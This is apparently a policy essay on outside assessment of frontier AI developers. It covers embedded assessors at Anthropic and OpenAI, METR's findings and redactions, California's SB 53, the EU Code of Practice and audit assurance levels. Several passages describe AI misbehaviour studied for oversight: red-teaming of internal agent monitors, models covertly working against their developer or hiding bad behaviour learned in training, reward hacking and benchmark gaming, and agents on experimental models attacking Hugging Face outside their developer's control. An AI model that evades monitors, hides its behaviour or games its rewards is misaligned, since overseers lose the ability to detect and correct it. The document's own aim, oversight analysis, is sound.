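| Standard | The framework as written | A short list of controls | A full list of controls |
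| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| Effect of a breach | No delay | Certain actions wait until the company complies in a few key areas | Certain actions wait until the company complies in key areas |
| Timing | When convenient | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist version would be cheap and might help a company get used to being questioned. But organisation charts show only how a company intends to govern itself. In the biology example, the reviewer would learn who was supposed to approve the tests, but not whether anyone had run them. The public would learn only that a review had taken place, so a company that failed badly could still truthfully say it had been reviewed.

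Even the comprehensive version would let a company go ahead while it was breaking parts of its framework. That seems sensible for a late meeting or a missing signature but would be much harder to defend for a missed test, so it matters a great deal which areas the company and the reviewer call "key".

Anthropic and G42 had both promised to commission roughly yearly compliance reviews by the time the paper came out. More than 18 months later, each company should have been due for at least one review, but neither appears to have published one or announced that one took place.

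Either company could have commissioned a review without publishing the result. That would keep the promise in its framework, but never mentioning the review would break paragraph VIII. A company that commissioned no review would have broken its framework's promise.

Anthropic may now be trying to meet this need in another way. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 that evaluators working inside the company would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", in a passage that Gyges quotes. Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. In October, Anthropic named another evaluator, Accenture, a consulting firm that the 2025 paper had suggested as a possible compliance reviewer.

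## Assessors working inside developers

An embedded assessor works inside a developer for a period, with access to some of its internal systems and staff. In early 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking the systems it uses to monitor its own AI agents. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, and METR published the results in October. Both exercises exposed new vulnerabilities. Outsiders with only the finished model could not have found them, because the weaknesses were in software the developers run internally.

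By then the heads of several developers had promised much more than three-week visits.

### The promises of September 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the first promise. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Amodei also promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic's safety practices, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026).

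Governments and competitors can't see from outside how fast a company is improving its unreleased models, so they have little reason to trust a promise to slow down unless someone independent can check it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 12 September by pledging that his company would do the same, and give its evaluators employee-level access too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, treats this as a firm commitment and judges OpenAI's later conduct against it. Six days after the pledge, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded assessors. Its signatories welcomed public calls for such assessors from Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

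On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026). Basu summed up the president's terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

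The companies promised less in the accord than Amodei and Altman had promised on their own. Anthropic says the companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could do that without letting anyone into the building, by hiring a firm to test a finished model for ten days, as several developers were already doing.

It is unclear what Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft have done since their leaders' promises, or whether Meta has made a similar one. Google and Meta had at least shown METR some of their internal models in its pilot earlier in the year. Anthropic and OpenAI have since signed agreements with named assessors.

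### METR's place inside Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. The team has six members, and Anthropic gave them equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessment team.

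Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports, a point Boero (2026) put in his headline, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive information. The terms are a clear improvement on those of METR's 20 October review, which Anthropic could have blocked. Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to do that review before the announcement and did not get the new access.

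Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish all the relevant information. Some of it would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company's solution is to show the information to an outsider, who then tells the public what it implies. Anthropic also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially.

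The METR team's daily work resembles that of the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But bank examiners work for the government and can demand files that the bank would rather not share, whereas METR works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and it is in early talks with Hugging Face. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead Accenture's evaluation work, which will cover red-teaming, alignment and safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years.

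In that announcement, Anthropic also said that embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, and verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments. This verification would fill the gap in outside checks on adherence, but METR's published findings so far concern Anthropic's risks and speed.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. It described the agreements as a first phase that would focus on alignment and safeguards while models are in training or in use inside the company.

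| Assessor | Staff and time | Subject | What the public will get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch bad behaviour | A report on released models only |
| METR | Two assessments planned | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | METR's own findings |
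| Goodfire | A team of interpretability researchers | The inner workings of models in training | Some findings as the work proceeds |

All four can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting OpenAI's intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, OpenAI is to provide training data, records of changes to training, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training), along with researchers who can explain them. An assessor with these materials could find out, for instance, whether a model behaved worse halfway through training and then learned to hide it.

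OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot freely publish what it learns from conversations with staff. If an engineer mentions that colleagues routinely ignore a monitoring alarm, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it by other means, perhaps from logs. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

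This rule is partly reasonable, because one engineer may be wrong and readers can later hold the company to a formal attestation. But it also gives OpenAI a say over the kind of information that is hardest for an assessor to get from outside the company.

Transluce, a non-profit that studies the behaviour of AI models, has published the terms of its pilot with OpenAI in unusual detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to a handful of models with their raw written reasoning, selected alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

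At least one of the models is for internal use only, and Transluce cannot publish results about any such model. If it found, for example, that OpenAI's deception test missed half of an unreleased model's deceptive answers, it could tell the public only if it could show the same fault on a released model. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, where Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions. This gives a body with authority over OpenAI a version of the report that the company's managers have not edited, which most earlier testers could not do.

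METR's assignment comes closest to addressing the old complaint that outsiders see only finished models. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its behaviour, so the model may learn to cheat if cheating earns rewards. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access and can examine checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the run.

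Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to make improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire is not desperate to please OpenAI. But its assignment is to help OpenAI debug its training, which is closer to consulting than to independent assessment.

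### METR's findings of 5 November

METR began its first embedded assessment at Anthropic on 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay, and finished on 29 October. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. As usual, METR took no payment but accepted free use of AI models, mostly for analysing the data.

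According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave METR more access than METR expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models and the dates on which models became available to most of Anthropic's staff. These dates matter because a model can help build its successor for months before the public hears of the model, or without the public ever hearing of it.

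METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. These tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade.

| Measure | Speed relative to the earlier period |
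|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Benchmark index, other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark index, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how steeply the score rose before and after October 2025. A ratio of 1.9 means Anthropic made nearly two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year.

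The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in this figure because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. METR tried other assumptions, and most fitted the data about equally well but gave answers ranging from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. Anthropic's progress had also been fairly slow before late 2025, which may exaggerate the later rise. However, the scores of the newest unreleased models, which only someone inside the company could have included, made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

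The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train models. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026 but thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR sensibly gave these estimates little weight, since a researcher who writes code in a tenth of the time may still have to wait a week for a training run.

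### The early-warning threshold

On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers what Anthropic had told the public about these risks in August. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

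The two judgements are compatible, because a company sets an early-warning threshold to be alerted before the danger is high. The threshold here appears to be a doubling in the speed of research, one of the two conditions in Anthropic's policy for treating AI research as automated.

According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research substantially, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be below that estimate than above it, but added that exceeding a factor of two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

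The published sentence reflected Anthropic's central estimate fairly but conveyed its doubts poorly. Nobody can measure research speed well enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so a confident "not yet" gave readers the wrong idea of how close the company was to the research threshold. The difference could also have practical effects, because crossing that threshold can oblige Anthropic to commission a full external review. In this case METR was reviewing the report anyway.

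METR's October estimate raises the same problem with the policy's wording. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone has raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, short of a doubling. But the policy counts any doubling whose causes plausibly include automation, so other causes can make up the difference. Anthropic could still reply that progress on well-specified tasks is narrower than AI progress as a whole, and METR's evidence is indeed weaker for open-ended work.

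An assessment meant as an early warning should also be prompt. METR's verdict on the July models appeared almost four months later, after Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. It is unclear whether METR's findings were connected to Anthropic's reported activation of part of its safety policy in November.

### The redacted evidence

METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

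Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster, according to Brinsa's account of an Associated Press story.

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic to ask about the basis for the redactions. Pip White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, answered a week later. White (2026) broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

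Anthropic's reason deserves some weight. If the missing pages explain how a company doubled its speed, publishing them would help its rivals do the same, which is the opposite of what Amodei called for in September. But the pages would also be very valuable to Anthropic as trade secrets, and an outsider cannot tell which concern led to a particular cut.

The argument is also a weaker reason to refuse confidential disclosure than to refuse publication. Under paragraph VII of the Seoul commitments, a company that cannot publish something should share it with trusted actors, as appropriate. Anthropic can fairly say that it did so by showing METR the evidence, and the UK government is not its home government. Still, in the same letter White praised Anthropic's partnership with UK AISI but did not offer to let the institute's specialists read the missing pages for the committee.

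Making the evidence public would also have let other experts examine it. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to put it together, so a second or third group might have read it differently.

### What outsiders want from these arrangements

The signatories of the open letter of 18 September include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They ask that evaluators be independent of the developer and have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. They want developers to embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree. They also want evaluators to be able to communicate directly with the board and to be protected from retaliation by limits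 on lawsuits and by funding that would continue after an unfavourable report.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes fairly close to the access that the letter's signatories call for. Its redactions may also be acceptable under the letter, because the signatories allow developers to protect critical interests in intellectual property, security and public safety through a time-limited process. A developer could therefore remove most of the best evidence and still meet the letter's condition.

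OpenAI's terms are further from the letter. Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, signed it in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce accepted a pilot with access that it said was "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce published the shortfall and took the pilot as a first step, but its decision shows how little bargaining power an assessor has when the only alternative is to stay outside the developer.

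The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published a more detailed proposal, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Jacob Charnock and seven co-authors, on 21 September. It examines seven design questions: scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation. The table applies these questions to METR's first assessment at Anthropic and Transluce's pilot at OpenAI.

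| Design question | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | How far AI is speeding up research | How well internal alignment tests work |
| Information gathering | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Selected models, tests, transcripts and documents |
| Duration | Eleven weeks | Six weeks |
| Timing | Report came almost four months after the July models | Starts in December, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
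| Terms of engagement | No payment; Anthropic could refuse requests | No payment; OpenAI approves staff and extra access |
| Disclosure | Anthropic can redact non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
| Escalation | Unclear | OpenAI executives, then a board committee |

GovAI recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear routes for escalation. An assessor who visits for six weeks sees only what happens in that period, and the developer knows the dates in advance. Continuous presence would make it harder for the developer to make its practices look better beforehand. Quarterly reports would also better match the pace of the field, since a developer can now release several models in three months.

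The paper recommends that assessors begin with three areas: how a developer monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. OpenAI's pilots cover monitoring and alignment, so they follow the advice on subject matter quite well. Anthropic's first assessment dealt with research speed, which seems a reasonable choice because that speed determines how long everyone has to get the other three areas right.

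### Can an invited assessor be a check?

Dave Karpf (2026) objects to the whole approach in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

Supporters of embedded assessors can accept most of this. The open letter's signatories call such assessments a complement to other oversight, and Transluce says they cannot replace public accountability. Amodei has since proposed principles for legislation in a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The danger remains that a government will treat the presence of assessors as a reason to do nothing else, whatever their supporters intend.

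SE Gyges makes a more specific objection, that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority and that social ties between the two staffs might make METR reluctant to provoke the company. Anthropic can indeed revoke it, but the company has now announced the arrangement publicly and answered a parliamentary committee about its results, so it would need to explain an abrupt end to METR's access. METR also used its position to contradict the company's answer, "not yet by a factor of 2", on the one question that could trigger duties under the company's policy, which a captured assessor probably would not have done.

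That is only one case, and the disagreement was mild. METR accepted that the risk was low, so its verdict did not require Anthropic to delay a model or lose money. The better test will come when an assessor thinks a developer should stop something.

Money is a bigger worry with Accenture than with METR. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting the problem, and someone has to pay until a better system exists. However, Accenture also makes its money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. If much of that work involves Anthropic's models, the firm would fail the open letter's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the developer.

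Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, thinks the science is not yet advanced enough to justify talk of "verifying" and "auditing" (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Her argument would apply even to a perfectly independent assessor. An accountant checks a company's figures against agreed standards, but there are no settled methods for assessing the risk of losing control of AI, and companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. A model may do well on an alignment benchmark only because training taught it to game the benchmark. Cotra concludes that the evidence itself should be public, so that researchers can argue about it and develop standards.

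METR's November assessment supports her view. Its headline figure depends on judgements that reasonable people inside METR disagreed about, and outsiders who want to join the argument do not have most of the best evidence. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that repeatable tests matter as well as access. Anthropic has withheld scores, so outsiders cannot repeat an analysis of them.

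The practical reply is that without redactions there would probably have been no report. Anthropic would not have published the scores of its unreleased models to satisfy its critics. Before November the public had the company's word that research was less than twice as fast. Now the public also has an outside estimate, a range and a description of what is missing. Assessors can push for more each time, and METR's table of withheld evidence gives them and others specific items to request.

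The dispute over OpenAI is mainly about a broken or unfinished promise. Mowshowitz is glad that the company chose credible assessors when nobody was forcing it to, but says the pilots clearly fall short of the employee-level access that Altman pledged. OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible, but did not mention Altman's pledge. He takes the omission as a sign that the company is retreating to the weaker promise, though he hopes he is wrong. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

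OpenAI could respond that it should start with narrow pilots before giving outsiders broad access to its systems, especially after its security trouble in the summer. Its plan for a broader assessment with Transluce in early 2027 is consistent with that explanation, but the two organizations have not settled the details. Transluce will publish what access it requested during the pilot, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers can then compare the access OpenAI gave with Altman's pledge item by item.

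## Laws and audit standards on outside assessment

No law obliges OpenAI to give Transluce the access that Altman pledged, and nobody can fine a signatory for ignoring paragraph VIII. Two newer sets of rules are backed by law. California requires large developers to disclose outside involvement, and the European Union expects them to arrange it for their riskiest models.

### California's disclosure rule

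California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer must publish a transparency report on its website by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains. Every report gives basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", which the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists among the requirements.

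A frontier model here is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation. The third-party clause therefore applies to companies like Google and Microsoft but probably not to a start-up like Magic. Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger. A developer that found a more efficient way to train could build a more capable model below the limit and would not have to report on it.

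The word "extent" means that a yes or no is not enough. A developer that hired one contractor for a week should not give the same answer as one that let three institutes test its model for a month. But the clause does not require developers to name the evaluators, give dates or publish the findings in the evaluators' own words. A developer that used no outsiders can say so and comply, as under paragraph VIII. The clause also covers only assessments of catastrophic risk, not outside checks on whether the developer's framework is adequate or the developer follows it.

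SB 53 improves on paragraph VIII mainly by setting a deadline. Google took 22 days to publish a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the Seoul text set no deadline that its critics could cite. SB 53 would have required the report at deployment, though Google might still have argued that an "experimental" release did not count. Companies that already publish detailed model reports have little extra to do, because a model card can satisfy the requirement and developers may make necessary redactions, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

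An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without strong third-party verification, the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The group quoted a report on AI policy in California that used the tobacco industry as an example of how companies can distort public understanding.

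That warning seems right, because the state has no routine way to check a developer's claim that outsiders tested its model "extensively".

New York's RAISE Act also relies on disclosure and does not require an outside audit. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it close to SB 53. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

### Penalties and the case against OpenAI

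A large developer that fails to publish a compliant report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, which is a small sum for a company of that size. Only the state's attorney general can bring the case, under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. A campaign group such as PauseAI could complain to the attorney general but could not seek the penalty.

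The same penalty applies if a large developer breaks its own framework, which could matter more than the disclosure clause. Once a framework includes a promise to use outside reviewers, keeping that promise would no longer be purely voluntary. But this may depend on which document legally counts as the framework. Anthropic promises its yearly compliance review in its Responsible Scaling Policy and has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes. If only the second document counts, Anthropic could skip the review without breaking the law.

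California does not appear to have penalised anyone over the third-party clause. Its most prominent action against a developer concerns the Hugging Face incident. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His office said it was also monitoring whether the AI industry complied with California's laws.

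California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November, accusing it of endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)). The state alleges that hundreds of agents running on experimental models attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days in July (California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53.

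The state also alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigations. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. No court has yet tested these allegations. If they are true, even a state with legal powers struggled to get the internal records that outside assessors usually can only request. The state could respond by suing, but an assessor that pushes too hard may lose its access.

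### The European Union's code

The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, including by demanding information, access to a model or a recall, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (EU Artificial Intelligence Act, 2025). Under the AI Act, the Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

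Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice that independent experts drafted. Nine of the twenty Seoul signatories have signed its Safety and Security chapter: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* does not include Meta or any of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments. Signing the code is voluntary, and a company can withdraw at any time, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that withdraws must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

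The chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) is an unofficial copy of the full text. Before putting such a model on the EU market, a company must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate each systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests. There are two exceptions.

One exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a model whose risks the company has already found acceptable. The new model must not create a materially different way for the harm to happen or score materially higher on relevant benchmarks, and the company must have no other reason to think the risk has increased. A cheaper, weaker version of an existing model might qualify, but a new flagship usually should not, because the company is selling it as more capable. If two models answer nearly every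 question on a benchmark correctly, their scores will look the same even if one is much more capable. The Code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks, but METR could not find tasks hard enough to show the limits of Mythos 5, so even the best benchmarks may not reveal a real difference.

The other exception is for a company that searches early, for example by holding a public call for 20 business days, and cannot find a qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain to the Commission's AI Office how it met the conditions. This improves on OpenAI's promise to use third parties "when available and feasible", because the company has to look for an evaluator and account for not finding one.

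An evaluator is independent under the Code if it does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or in its management, and is free from the developer's control. This seems to allow an ordinary fee but rule out a firm that gets much of its income from the developer. The developer must give evaluators enough access, information and time. Depending on the test, access may include the model's internal workings, its written reasoning and a version with few safeguards. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests. METR had 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5, and SecureBio had 18 calendar days with GPT-6.2 Astra. Both periods are well short of the Code's figure, but neither proves a breach, because the figure is an example and other evaluators may have had longer.

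The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires the developer to report the results to the AI Office. The report must include any available reports by outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow, and explain why the developer chose those evaluators. It must also describe the access the developer gave them and whether their input affected its decision to go ahead. The developer must submit the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The AI Office can accept a delay of up to 15 business days if the developer acts in good faith and sends an interim report.

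The public may see much less, because companies have to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes this difference from SB 53, under which developers report publicly. Californians can read the report but have no way to check it. The AI Office can ask for the evidence, although outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has done so.

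Outside evaluation continues after release. Companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with few safeguards, and publish the criteria for choosing them. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. That gives evaluators more freedom than Anthropic's main bug bounty. The Code's protection appears to cover only evaluators the company has selected, so the doctoral student testing a chatbot in Zulu could still lose her account. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice* welcomed the outside evaluations but asked for more guidance and robust safe harbours.

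The Code also requires a company to assess whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed that framework, two subjects that SB 53's third-party clause leaves out. The company must do this at least every 12 months once its model is on the market, but it does the assessment itself, and the Code does not require an outsider to check the result.

| | Paragraph VIII | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
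| Must outsiders be involved? | No | No | Yes, for each systemic risk, with two exceptions |
| Must the developer disclose their involvement? | Yes, as a voluntary promise | Yes, by deployment | Yes, normally by the time the model goes on the market |
| To whom? | Not specified | The public | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| What is the penalty? | None | Up to $1 million per violation | Fines, recalls and other measures under the AI Act |

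Larkfield, the imaginary developer whose hired testers got its model to help with a pathogen, shows the practical difference. In California, it could probably comply by stating that a security firm had tested the model for ten days and that the risk had stayed below its threshold. Under the EU Code, it would have to give the AI Office all the test results relevant to the risk, including the one from the eighth day. The firm's contract might keep the firm's report out of the file, but the AI Office would know enough to ask Larkfield why it went ahead.

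### What a full audit would add

Brundage and colleagues propose frontier AI audits, which they define as outside auditors verifying a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluating its practices, as well as its systems, against relevant standards. Both tasks depend on deep, secure access to non-public information.

Suppose a developer says that its filters block 99% of dangerous questions about pathogens. An auditor assessing both adherence and adequacy would check that figure and whether the company's policy, the law or good industry practice calls for more.

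The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) because audits can differ greatly in how much auditors take on trust. At higher levels, auditors need more access, including to model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Access and reliance on the company | Status in January 2026 |
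|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Some non-public information; heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best current practice, and the proposed starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More about risks across the whole company | More non-public information; less reliance on the company's statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
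| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | A wider range of systems, processes and risks; at AAL-4, that the company has not deceived the auditor in any important way | The deepest access; few claims taken on trust | Not yet feasible |

Most outside testing falls below AAL-1, the first level, because the testers have so little access. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's November 2026 assessment at Anthropic probably falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. METR had unusually deep access, but it examined only the speed of research and relied mostly on Anthropic's own data.

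### Lessons from other industries

Serious outside scrutiny has often come only after a disaster. American drug companies did not need approval before selling a medicine until after a sulfanilamide preparation killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation was a partial exception, because industry leaders supported a 1926 law on certification. They thought aircraft needed federal safety standards to reach their commercial potential. Brundage and colleagues hope AI developers will see a similar advantage in audits, which could reassure customers, investors and insurers.

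Financial auditing shows that companies can let outsiders examine very sensitive records. Its methods are useful too, since auditors check both individual figures and the internal controls that produce them, and they distinguish mistakes from fraud. But conflicts of interest have persisted despite the reforms that followed Enron, and auditors can follow procedures closely and still miss a larger problem.

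The public tends to think a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less. Accountants call this an expectations gap. AI already has a similar problem, since a hurried reader of Anthropic's report on Opus 5.5 could mistake METR's preliminary test for confirmation. Stating an assurance level could help readers see how much the auditor had taken on trust.

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are a warning against letting manufacturers certify too much of their own work. The EU Code runs a similar risk because it leaves companies to assess their own adherence. Penetration testing is a more encouraging example because testers can attack a system and still work with its owner to repair it, as CAISI did with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent.

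### Objections to auditing

Audits that provide more assurance cost more. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to reduce the cost but not eliminate it. They would reserve the most demanding audits for the most capable systems. They also want most developers to take part, because otherwise careful developers would pay for audits and their competitors would not, which is a good argument for requiring audits by law.

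Too few people can do outside assessments. Proposed remedies include accrediting assessors by grade and specialism, and having firms pool their expertise. These may help in time, but METR's small team is already working for several developers, and accreditation does not itself add experts. If governments required audits of every frontier developer next year, some companies would probably end up with auditors who knew less than the staff they were questioning.

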